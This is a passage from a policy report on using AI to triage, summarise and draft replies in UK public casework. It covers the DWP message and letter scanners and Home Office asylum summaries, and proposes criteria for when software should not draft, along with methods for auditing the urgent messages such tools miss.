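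Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work, including having agents review one another's work, giving them a shared group chat, and telling each one that it was personally responsible for safety. Even a rule requiring agents to escalate any safety concern to the manager didn't close the gap in the sepsis experiment, because an agent can't escalate a problem it never looked for.

The most reliable remedy combined two measures. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and one agent was made safety lead, assigned to check the finished system and allowed to change any part of it. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with both measures than with an ordinary team. The gain was 26 points with a safety lead alone and 15 with the written requirements alone. All the models were Anthropic's,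 and the agents were building software, not answering people in trouble.

Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy would still be easy to try in casework. With Message B, one agent reads the polite covering note and rates the message routine, another reads the attachment and records a refusal, and a third writes a reply promising an answer in 15 working days. A lead agent should check the combined result against a written rule, such as "no case with a running appeal period gets a reply date after the deadline", and be able to stop the reply and escalate the case. If it escalates the case, a named person still has to receive it.

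### Does escalation only move the overload?

If an office is already behind, sending more cases to its staff could give them a second queue marked "urgent". That would certainly happen if the system escalated everything, or if every flag required a long phone call. In the invented queue of 1,000 messages, the system flags 60, of which 16 are urgent. Phoning all 60 senders for 20 minutes each would take 20 hours, nearly 15 of them spent on people with no urgent problem.

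If a caseworker instead spends two minutes reading each flagged message first, checking all 60 takes two hours, about an hour and a half of which goes to false alarms. If the 16 urgent cases then take an hour each, the total is 18 hours, but the office would have owed these people 16 of those hours anyway. Reading all 1,000 messages at the same pace would take more than 33 hours.

The objection is stronger when there are more urgent cases than staff can handle. If everyone trained to help a suicidal constituent is already on the phone, changing the alerts won't free anyone to respond. Raising the alert threshold to match the number of staff on shift would only hide the shortage. A manager can instead postpone newsletters and replies to mass campaigns, borrow trained staff from another office or pay for more. The office should log every escalation that nobody accepts in time and give the log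 to the MP or the department's leadership each week, so that they can see how many people the office is failing and at what hours.

Passing a case to another organisation can also move the overload there without helping anyone. Rushanara Ali's three letters to DWP would have counted as escalation under most definitions. A caseworker should keep such a case open until a named person at the other organisation accepts it, and should have a senior contact there to phone if nobody does.

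## Drafting replies, and when not to draft

An AI may have drafted a reply before a caseworker opens the message. The draft saves typing, but it also gives the caseworker a ready-made idea of what the message is about. Message A, the rent query, ends with the line "It won't be anyone's problem for much longer." A draft reply might begin: "Thank you for getting in touch about your housing payment. I'm sorry that it has gone down by £42, and I will ask why." A caseworker would check the amount, perhaps make the wording warmer, and send it. Nothing in the draft would prompt them to go back to the sender's last line.

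### How drafts change what doctors write

The best evidence on AI-drafted replies comes from doctors answering patient messages. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), six cancer doctors each answered 26 invented messages, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 others. The doctors' unaided replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160.

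The edited replies also had much the same content as the drafts. Doctors who started from a draft sent more general education and self-care advice than those who wrote without one, and less often told the patient to come in or said what they themselves would do next. They may also have been less likely to recommend urgent care, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

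In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), a doctor judged that GPT-4's draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. The usual reason was that the draft didn't tell the patient to get immediate care, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. The Lancet Digital Health published the study in 2024, and GPT-4 is now so old that its error rate is mainly of historical interest. The findings about how drafts affect doctors may be less outdated, because even a harmless draft can steer the person editing it. The doctors did make bigger changes to the drafts they considered dangerous, so they weren't simply approving everything.

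But reviewers have to notice that a draft is dangerous before they can fix it. In a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, doctors left two-thirds of the flawed drafts uncorrected, and only one doctor fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. They may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient was at risk, but they also had only 18 messages to get through, which may have made careful reading easier.

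Checking can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A caseworker who has skimmed the message, or read only a summary of it, can't check the draft against their memory of what the person said, as a doctor can with notes of their own appointment.

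Clinicians have left most AI drafts unused in live pilots. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the pilot with 20% use, the time clinicians spent reading or writing did not change, but they reported less exhaustion, which would matter to MPs' offices that keep losing staff. In another pilot, clinicians spent longer reading and sent longer replies, with no change in reply time. All of these pilots used GPT-4, and newer models may save more time.

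### Questions that drafts don't ask

The right reply to an unclear message is often a question. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to patients of an American hospital system. They tested the drafts on 700 messages. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes the study as an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, but that count includes about 144,000 used to train models. The table gives the share of replies that contained each element, with the AI figures averaged over three small open models.

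| The reply | Clinicians | Untrained AI | AI trained on past replies | AI trained to include what clinicians valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Asks about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Gives a medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Says what to do if things change or get worse | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

The untrained models gave explanations and advice when a clinician would often have asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

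Training on past replies made the drafts more concise, but they still contained almost no questions, and safety-netting advice nearly disappeared. An office that trains a drafting tool on its own sent mail could have the same problem. Seegmiller and colleagues got more questions with a simpler method. When they described the elements of a good reply in the prompt, the share of drafts with questions about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%.

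They estimate that the best models would cut clinicians' editing by 25% to 26%. A reply written by another clinician would have cut it by 24%, so much of the remaining editing reflects differences between clinicians. Tim Burdick, a doctor on the team, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if staff change less than 30% of it, and thinks that changing 75% may take longer than starting afresh. The best drafts in his own study would have needed close to 75% changed. He also reports that doctors he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, so drafts may be most useful for simple replies.

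### The Home Office's asylum summaries

A summary can mislead its reader in the same way as a draft, and checking it takes longer if the original runs to 50 pages. The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the staff who decide the claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a pilot in which staff logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Staff with summaries spent 23 minutes less (32%) reviewing the interview transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Reviewers found the decisions in both groups about equally sound.

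However, specialists checked every summary before the decision-makers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information, so the pilot couldn't show how a bad summary would affect decisions. The summaries also didn't cite where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple.

The Home Office gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. By July, its specialists had sampled 203 summaries and failed 22% of them, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or about 15% of the original sample. Both rates are well above the pilot's 9%, although the specialists may have applied a different test. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that the sample was only 0.3% of the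 summaries produced in those months. The campaign group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool.

Some summaries that passed may also have left out something vital. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's explanation of its marking. A summary fails if it is no use for getting oriented in the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score for this can't make it fail. In principle, a summary could leave out a claimant's account of torture and still pass.

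Ministers answer that staff must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, according to the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026). Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes came from time spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that staff read the summary instead of the transcript. That goes a little too far, since someone who knows the outline of a case can read faster without skipping anything. But the Home Office hasn't published evidence of how closely staff now read. Claimants would be best placed to notice a missing fact, but they don't see the summary or learn that AI wrote one.

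The borders inspector has asked the campaigners for more information while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office told WIRED that it would publish updated evaluations.

### Keeping the sentence that matters

A summary usually keeps what a text is mainly about, and a sign of danger may be a brief aside. Message A might become "Housing payment down £42 a month, landlord wants the difference, asks if this is correct." Every word of that is accurate, but the possible reference to suicide has gone. An office can reduce this risk in several ways:

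- Don't summarise short messages. A caseworker can read Message A in about 15 seconds.
- Run the urgency check on the original message and its attachments, never on the summary.
- Link each statement in the summary to the sentence it came from, and display any sentence with no link in full. For Message A, the last line would then appear by itself under "Not in the summary". With a 50-page transcript too much would be left over, so the software could display only unlinked passages about danger, health, family or dates.
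- Show the caseworker the message first, and the draft only after they have noted in a few words what the sender needs. This would take seconds, though nobody seems to have tested whether it makes people more likely to catch a bad draft.

### Limits on legal advice

A draft can also give advice that the office isn't allowed to give. In the UK, section 84 of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 makes it a criminal offence to give immigration advice in the course of a business without being regulated or otherwise entitled, as solicitors are. The House of Commons Library explains that this means advice about a particular person's asylum claim, permission to enter or stay, citizenship or removal. The Act applies whether or not the business makes a profit, so advice charities need authorisation too. How the Act affects MPs is less clear, because the regulator, the Immigration Advice Authority,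 has published no position on elected representatives. The Library suggests that recommending a specialist may often be best.

Each US state has its own rules against practising law without a licence. Generally, anyone can explain what the law says but only lawyers can apply it to somebody's circumstances, though states draw that line in different places. Federal exceptions allow people claiming Social Security to choose a representative who isn't a lawyer, and allow charity workers accredited by the Justice Department to handle immigration cases. A congressional office can't assume that either exception covers its chatbot.

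These rules apply to the content of a reply, so they still apply when an office has software write it. A disclaimer such as "this is not legal advice" is unlikely to help if the next sentence advises the person which grounds to appeal on.

When someone has had a refusal, an office's AI can still give the published time limit, link to the official form, list the documents the tribunal asks for, warn that writing to an MP doesn't extend the deadline, and explain how to find a regulated adviser. It should leave the adviser to say whether to appeal, on what grounds and with what evidence, and whether a new application would be better.

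Working out a deadline from someone's own letter falls between information and advice, because it applies a rule to an individual. But if nobody mentions the deadline, the person could lose their chance to appeal. An office could ask a regulated adviser to approve a standard deadline notice, with spaces for the date on the letter and the published limit. A caseworker would fill in and check both before sending the notice.

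### Four outcomes

The AI should decide whether to draft before it writes anything, since a caseworker who has read a draft can't easily put it out of mind. These criteria are a proposal:

| Outcome | When it applies | What staff get |
|---|---|---|
| Draft normally | No flag or risk marker, every necessary fact is available, and a mistake would be easy to put right | A complete reply to check |
| Draft with marked gaps | As above, but a fact is missing that staff can look up or safely ask for | A reply that the software won't send until someone has filled each gap |
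| Facts and options, no reply | The case needs legal or specialist judgment, or involves a running deadline or a decision against the person | Quoted facts, dates and possible next steps, sent to a named specialist |
| No draft | Possible danger to life, abuse, another safeguarding concern, or doubt about who might read the reply | An escalation, while the sender gets the standard holding reply |

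The system should start at the bottom of the table and stop at the first row that fits the case. If it can't read the message or an attachment, it shouldn't draft. Preparing facts and options doesn't replace escalation, so a case with a deadline still goes to a caseworker within the usual time.

Marking gaps in a draft matters because a fluent guess can look like an answer. If someone asks why their payment fell, a model might write that it was "due to a change in your circumstances", which sounds official but could easily be wrong. The draft should instead say "Your payment fell because [check payment record]", which is awkward but clearly unfinished.

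### Applying the criteria

The AI does not draft a reply to Message A, and a caseworker phones the sender. If the sender is moving out and the caseworker has no other concern, the rent question still needs an answer. The AI can then draft one, leaving a gap for the reason the payment fell.

For Message B, the polite request for an update with a refusal attached, the AI should give the caseworker facts and options instead of a draft reply. A draft would probably promise to chase the Home Office, as the sender asked, which wouldn't help because the Home Office has already decided. The caseworker needs to know the type of decision, its date, the last day to appeal and that it is unclear whether the sender has appealed. The options might include lodging the appeal online, asking for more time and seeing a regulated adviser.

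Whether the AI drafts a reply to Message C, the change of address, depends on the file. If an earlier note mentions abuse, the AI writes nothing and a caseworker uses the contact method the woman has said is safe. If there is no such note, her message meets every criterion for a normal draft, so the criteria can't protect her. The ordinary template therefore has to leave the address out, and the software should stop the model from adding it "so that you can check it's right".

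An adverse decision letter needs similar care even though nobody has written in. Suppose a department is about to cut the benefit of someone whose file records a past suicide attempt. In Tamara Logan's case, the computer sent a standard letter. An AI could write a kinder one, but the decision could still be wrong if nobody rechecked it.

The AI should instead give a specialist the old and new amounts, the evidence behind the decision, the risk marker with its date, and the person's contact preferences. The specialist can recheck the decision, phone before the letter goes out, or arrange support. The formal notice still has to go out, and its legal wording should come from a fixed template. The department should delay the cut as well as the letter, or the claimant may learn about the cut from their bank balance. It should also date the letter the day it goes out, so that the delay doesn't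 use up the claimant's time to challenge the decision. If the file suggests that the person is in danger now, the AI should escalate the case and draft nothing.

### Faster replies or more caseworkers

MPs disagree about whether AI should draft their replies. In The House's *I use AI as an MP*, Mike Reader argues that it leaves more time for complex work. He employs caseworkers for difficult cases and uses ChatGPT himself when he gets too many emails, with a closed system set up to reflect his policies. Much of what he receives is identical campaign emails from many people.

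Terry Jermy would rather have more specialists. In The House's *MPs need more expert caseworkers to meet rising demands*, he describes a caseworker on his staff who deals only with special educational needs, supporting families through mediation, answering solicitors and attending tribunal hearings. Jermy argues that parents who come to an MP as a last resort need compassion that AI can't provide.

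Other MPs doubt that AI drafting saves time. Charlotte Nichols told PoliticsHome that having staff check everything an AI produces "sounds like more work, not less", and Noah Law, who uses AI for research, finds that the extra checks can make the work slower. Ben Obese-Jecty considers any use of ChatGPT for constituents' letters unacceptable and compares it to using an overseas call centre.

Reader and Jermy are largely talking about different messages. A draft may be adequate for the two-hundredth copy of a campaign email, but attending a tribunal takes a person. If AI saved two minutes on each of 300 such emails a week, an office would gain 10 hours, enough to phone many people in trouble. The hospital pilots give little reason to count on that saving, though campaign emails are simpler than medical questions. Any time saved would help urgent cases only if the office spent it on them, and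 it could just as easily spend it answering more campaign emails. Jermy's proposal has a more obvious benefit for hard cases, but it costs a salary, and offices would still have to deal with the routine mail.

### Does declining to draft delay help?

Under these criteria, someone asking about a road closure gets a finished draft, while someone who may be suicidal gets an automatic holding reply. Busy staff may approve the easy drafts first and leave the cases without drafts until later. This is a serious objection to the criteria, especially since many flags are false alarms, and people flagged by mistake would lose a useful draft.

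Most of that delay is avoidable. When a caseworker records that a flag was mistaken, the AI can draft the reply in seconds. In the invented queue of 1,000 messages, the 16 urgent cases that the system flags take about an hour each. If writing the letter takes ten minutes of that, drafts would save less than three of the 16 hours. Most of that time can still be saved later, because the AI can draft a letter from the caseworker's notes once they have spoken to the sender and decided what to do. By then, the draft can no longer influence what the caseworker thinks the case is about.

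The objection is harder to answer when nobody is available to take the escalated case. But a draft wouldn't help the sender then either, because it would wait for the same absent caseworker. Only an unchecked reply would arrive sooner, and the most dangerous drafts in Chen and colleagues' study typically failed to send someone for immediate care. A holding reply that specialists have approved in advance is safer. It could, for example, warn everyone that some appeal periods are as short as 10 or 14 days and link to official forms and free advice. The sender of Message B would then have something to act on over the weekend, even if the system couldn't open the attachment.

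## Testing the system and finding what it missed

An office can promptly escalate every message its AI flags and still not know which urgent messages the AI missed. The office finds out only if somebody opens a missed message, recognises the danger and reports it.

DWP relies on this for its journal tool, saying that staff will reply to missed messages in the ordinary way. That depends on having enough staff. In November a union report blamed understaffing for inappropriate sanctions and poor support for vulnerable claimants, according to Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026). Unions have their own reasons to argue for more staff, but an overworked case manager is plainly less likely to add a missing flag.

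Retraining on staff flags can make the problem worse. In the earlier illustration, the journal tool catches 15,800 urgent messages a month and misses 4,000. Suppose staff flag 400 of the 4,000. An analyst who assumed staff had flagged every missed message would calculate a recall of 98%, when the real figure is 80%. The other 3,600 messages would go into the training data labeled as safe. If staff were busier and flagged only 100, the calculated recall would rise above 99%.

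### Auditing the unflagged messages

The remedy is to have people read messages that the AI left unflagged:

1. Write down what counts as urgent, with difficult examples such as Message A.
2. Draw messages at random from everything the AI left unflagged in the past week, including any with attachments it couldn't open.
3. Mix in some flagged messages and hide every flag and score, so that readers can't tell what the AI made of each one.
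4. Have two trained people label each message separately, with the attachments and the sender's file open. A third person settles disagreements.
5. Pass any urgent message to the duty caseworker at once, because the sender may still need help.
6. Divide the number of urgent unflagged messages by the number of unflagged messages read. This gives the miss rate, and multiplying it by the total number of unflagged messages gives an estimate of how many the AI missed.
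7. Repeat the audit for each language, each channel (such as email, post or web form) and each group that the AI might serve badly.

The readers need the file partly because the journal doesn't contain everything. DWP tells staff to record threats of suicide or self-harm in a separate claimant history. In a joint claim, both partners can read the journal, so a caseworker has to follow up a missed sign of abuse another way.

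### How many messages to read

In the journal illustration, about 4,000 of 1.9 million unflagged messages are urgent, or 0.21%. A random sample of 10,000 should therefore contain about 21, though chance will push the number up or down. If the readers find *k* urgent messages, a rough 95% confidence interval is

k ± 1.96 × √k

For 21, that gives 12 to 30, and a more exact method gives 13 to 32. Scaling the second range up to the whole month suggests that the tool missed about 2,500 to 6,100 urgent messages, for a recall of 72% to 86%.

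That range is wide but useful. If true recall were 57%, as in the invented example of keyword-filtered labels, the sample would contain about 63 urgent messages, enough to clearly distinguish it from 80% recall. At two minutes a message and £15 an hour, each reader would cost about £5,000.

A sample of 1,000 would take much less work to review but would be nearly useless. It should contain about two urgent messages, but there is a 12% chance that it contains none. Even if it contains none, the miss rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 5,700 messages a month.

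An office can get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed messages are probably more common. Suppose the month's unflagged messages divide like this:

| | Just below the threshold | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged messages | 100,000 | 1.8 million |
| Urgent ones among them | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages read | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Urgent messages found | 90 | About 4 |
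| Messages that each one represents | 33 | 257 |

The readers would find about 94 missed messages instead of 21, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 21,000 messages drawn purely at random. The analyst must weight the results using the last row, because without the weights the estimate would be nearly 18,000 missed messages (from 94 in 10,000) instead of 4,000.

Reading only the messages near the threshold would probably miss Message A, because a phrase-based tool would probably score it very low. The readers would find few messages like it among the very low scores, but those few show where the tool is confidently wrong.

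Small groups need separate samples. If 2% of claimants' messages come from people writing in a second language, a random sample of 10,000 messages would include only about 200 of theirs, and probably no urgent ones. The office should also compare recall between groups, not just miss rates, because a group that sends twice as many urgent messages will have twice as many missed even if the tool works equally well for everyone.

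Checking for unequal treatment also requires data about the people affected. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), DWP could fully test its fraud model for Universal Credit advances (early, repayable payments) only for bias by age. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have made such systems "untestable for discrimination". DWP removes protected characteristics from letters before the letter scanner's model processes them, but auditors could still test the scanner for bias. They could use each letter's reference number to find the claimant's record and compare groups, without giving those details to the model.

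An MP's office that gets 2,000 emails a month, perhaps four of them urgent, can't learn much from a sample. Instead, somebody could read every email for a few months without seeing the AI's flags, and several offices could pool their results. An office can also send invented messages like A, B and C through its own web form on a Saturday and time how long a person takes to act. This tests every step from the form to the on-call phone, though it won't give a miss rate.

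### Measuring what happens to people

A tool with 95% recall does little good if its flags wait until Monday. DWP built the journal tool to speed up its responses, yet its transparency record gives no figure for how quickly staff now answer a flagged message. Besides recall, an office should measure at least four things:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a person acts | The time from a message's arrival to a useful step, such as a call that reaches the sender | An average hides the worst delays, and opening a message isn't acting on it |
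| Harm after contact | Lost appeals, evictions, hospital stays and deaths in the 90 days after a message | The office hears about only some of them, and better reporting can look like more harm |
| Escalations nobody answered | The share of alerts that no one accepts in time, by hour and day | Someone can accept an alert and then do nothing |
| Waits of unflagged people | The typical and longest waits, before and after the AI's introduction | If only answered messages count, the longest waits disappear from the figures |

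Whenever the office learns of a death, an eviction or a lost appeal, it can also retrieve the person's earlier messages and check whether the AI flagged them. DWP could add this check to its internal process reviews. The check would find some of the most serious misses, which a random sample might never include, but only when the office learns of the harm.

### Running a new system silently

An office can test a new system before depending on it by running a silent trial. The AI processes live messages and stores its results where caseworkers can't see them, while staff continue with the old process. Trained readers then label the messages on which the AI and staff disagreed, along with random samples of those on which they agreed. The messages that neither flagged matter most, since the AI and staff may have missed the same people.

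DWP reviewed its letter scanner's results daily, but staff could see which letters the tool had picked out, so the review wasn't a blind comparison. The department did keep its existing casework running alongside the tool, which protects people if the tool fails.

Testing the AI with its flags hidden from caseworkers causes an ethical problem if it flags a message about an overdose. One trained person outside the casework team should therefore receive any flag for immediate danger and step in if nobody has acted within minutes. The office should log each intervention so that it doesn't credit the old process with the rescue.

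The trial has to last until there are enough urgent messages to compare. An MP's office that gets four a month would need more than six months to collect 25, so it could also run last year's emails through the system.

A silent trial can't show how caseworkers will behave once they see flags. They may answer flagged people sooner but read other messages less carefully. A large department could switch the flags on for a few randomly chosen teams, then compare their missed messages and waiting times with those of the other teams before extending the flags more widely.

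### After a serious incident

When someone comes to serious harm after writing in, reviewers need to reconstruct what happened to the message. The office therefore has to store certain records beforehand: the original message, the text the AI processed, its score, the threshold, the versions of the model and rule table, and who opened the message and when.

DWP's letter scanner might be hard to investigate because DWP deletes the data it uses to classify a letter and gives the model version as "N/A" in its published record. Reviewers could rescan the stored letter, but the result might differ if the thresholds had changed since the first scan.

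If the AI did miss the message, the office should first search recent unflagged messages for similar ones, since other people may be waiting for the same reason. It can then correct the rule or model and add the case to its tests, with several rewordings, because adding only the exact phrase would fix only that wording. Reviewers should do the same after a near miss, such as when a caseworker happens to open an unflagged message in time.

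### Telling people that software scans their messages

Claimants can't report that a scanner missed them if they don't know it exists. Toth reported in *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (January 2025) that DWP did not tell claimants about its letter scanner. DWP had concluded in an internal data protection assessment that people whose letters it scanned "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called it deeply troubling to process such sensitive information without claimants' knowledge and consent.

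Her point about knowledge is stronger than her point about consent. According to DWP's *Personal information charter*, the department doesn't need consent for processing that forms part of its public functions. But DWP also says it meets people's right to be informed through the charter, which doesn't mention scanning letters or journal messages for signs of risk. It says only that DWP uses AI to deliver services, and profiling to offer people additional support.

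DWP has since described both scanners publicly through the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, central government must publish a record, or show how it plans to, for tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or interact directly with the public. This requirement doesn't cover MPs' offices or advice charities. By April 2026, departments and other bodies had published 125 records, all but nine of them since the start of 2025. Twelve of the 125 came from DWP.

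The requirement comes from government policy, not legislation. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can complain when a department misuses an exemption under freedom of information law, but have no equivalent route for these records. The charity's *Around the world in AI regulation* calls for a statutory duty to publish them and for departments to notify the people affected.

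The records are valuable to researchers, who would otherwise know very little about the journal tool. A claimant in trouble is unlikely to look one up, so DWP also needs a notice beside the message box. It could read:

> Software checks messages for signs that someone needs urgent help, but it misses some. Staff read messages only in office hours. If anyone is in danger, call 999.

Some people may write less openly about abuse if they know that software checks their messages, and a few may exaggerate. But telling people in a notice that the software misses some messages gives them a reason to phone when they need help quickly.

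### Whether sorting counts as a decision

Public Law Project (2024) challenged DWP's use of automation on behalf of another charity, the Work Rights Centre. Its pre-action letter, a formal warning before a possible court case, concerned suspended Universal Credit payments and the fraud model for advances. The letter did not cover the vulnerability scanners, but one of its arguments could apply to them. A person may make the final decision on an advance, but the software alone picks which applications get extra checks. Public Law Project argued that this selection is itself an automated decision, and that DWP was failing to explain it to the people affected.

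These are one side's allegations, and Public Law Project was still exchanging letters with DWP that summer. The law on automated decisions has also changed since then, with new rules taking effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new rules are generally more permissive and rely more on safeguards. They apply when a system makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must then give people information about the decision, let them contest it and provide human intervention.

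*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO, includes an example close to a casework queue. A hospital's software predicts how urgent each patient is and sorts them accordingly. If no human is meaningfully involved, the ICO counts this as automated decision-making, even though the software doesn't choose anyone's treatment. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment when automated decisions are likely to put people at high risk.

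The law on this example isn't settled. A new Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), and its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still "forthcoming" in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November. DWP can also say that its case managers read the messages and can change the flags. That is a good answer if they read everything the same day, but if an unflagged message waits for weeks, the software has determined the wait before anyone reads it.

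Public bodies also have a continuing duty under the Equality Act to consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics. Public Law Project's letter cites court rulings that the duty is more demanding for novel digital systems, and that failing to monitor their effects can breach it. DWP completed equality assessments for both scanners, but an assessment done before launch can't show which people a system misses once it is in use.

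### Can a flag harm the people it passes over?

DWP's main defence is that its scanners don't decide anyone's benefit. It says the journal tool prioritises messages rather than making decisions, and that the letter scanner neither makes nor influences decisions about entitlement. Its transparency records therefore give "N/A" under appeals and review for both tools. In November it gave a similar assurance about a new model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, saying staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

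The defence holds up reasonably well for most people. In the earlier queueing example, flagging 5.2% of messages made the others wait only about 15 minutes longer. People the journal tool misses might have fared no better before it, since the specialists who flagged messages by hand also relied on keywords. The letter scanner is an additional check, so a letter it misses should still go through the ordinary process.

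But delay can affect a claimant's entitlement even if the software makes no decision about it. Suppose a claimant writes in the journal on Monday that she is in hospital and can't attend Thursday's appointment. The tool doesn't flag the message, and her case manager is working through the flagged ones first. On Friday, another official who hasn't seen the message imposes a sanction for missing the appointment, which reduces her payment.

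Staff may also take a missing flag as reassurance, especially since DWP's guidance says that worrying messages should be flagged automatically. If the old process would have caught a message that the tool missed, the tool has left the sender worse off.

"N/A" is therefore the wrong entry for appeals, at least for the journal tool. A claimant who wants to challenge her place in the queue needs a phone number for someone who can open her message that day, because a tribunal would take far longer than the wait itself. Afterwards, she should be able to find out whether the software flagged her message and when a person first read it. If the delay led to a sanction, DWP should reconsider the sanction without making her prove that the software was at fault.
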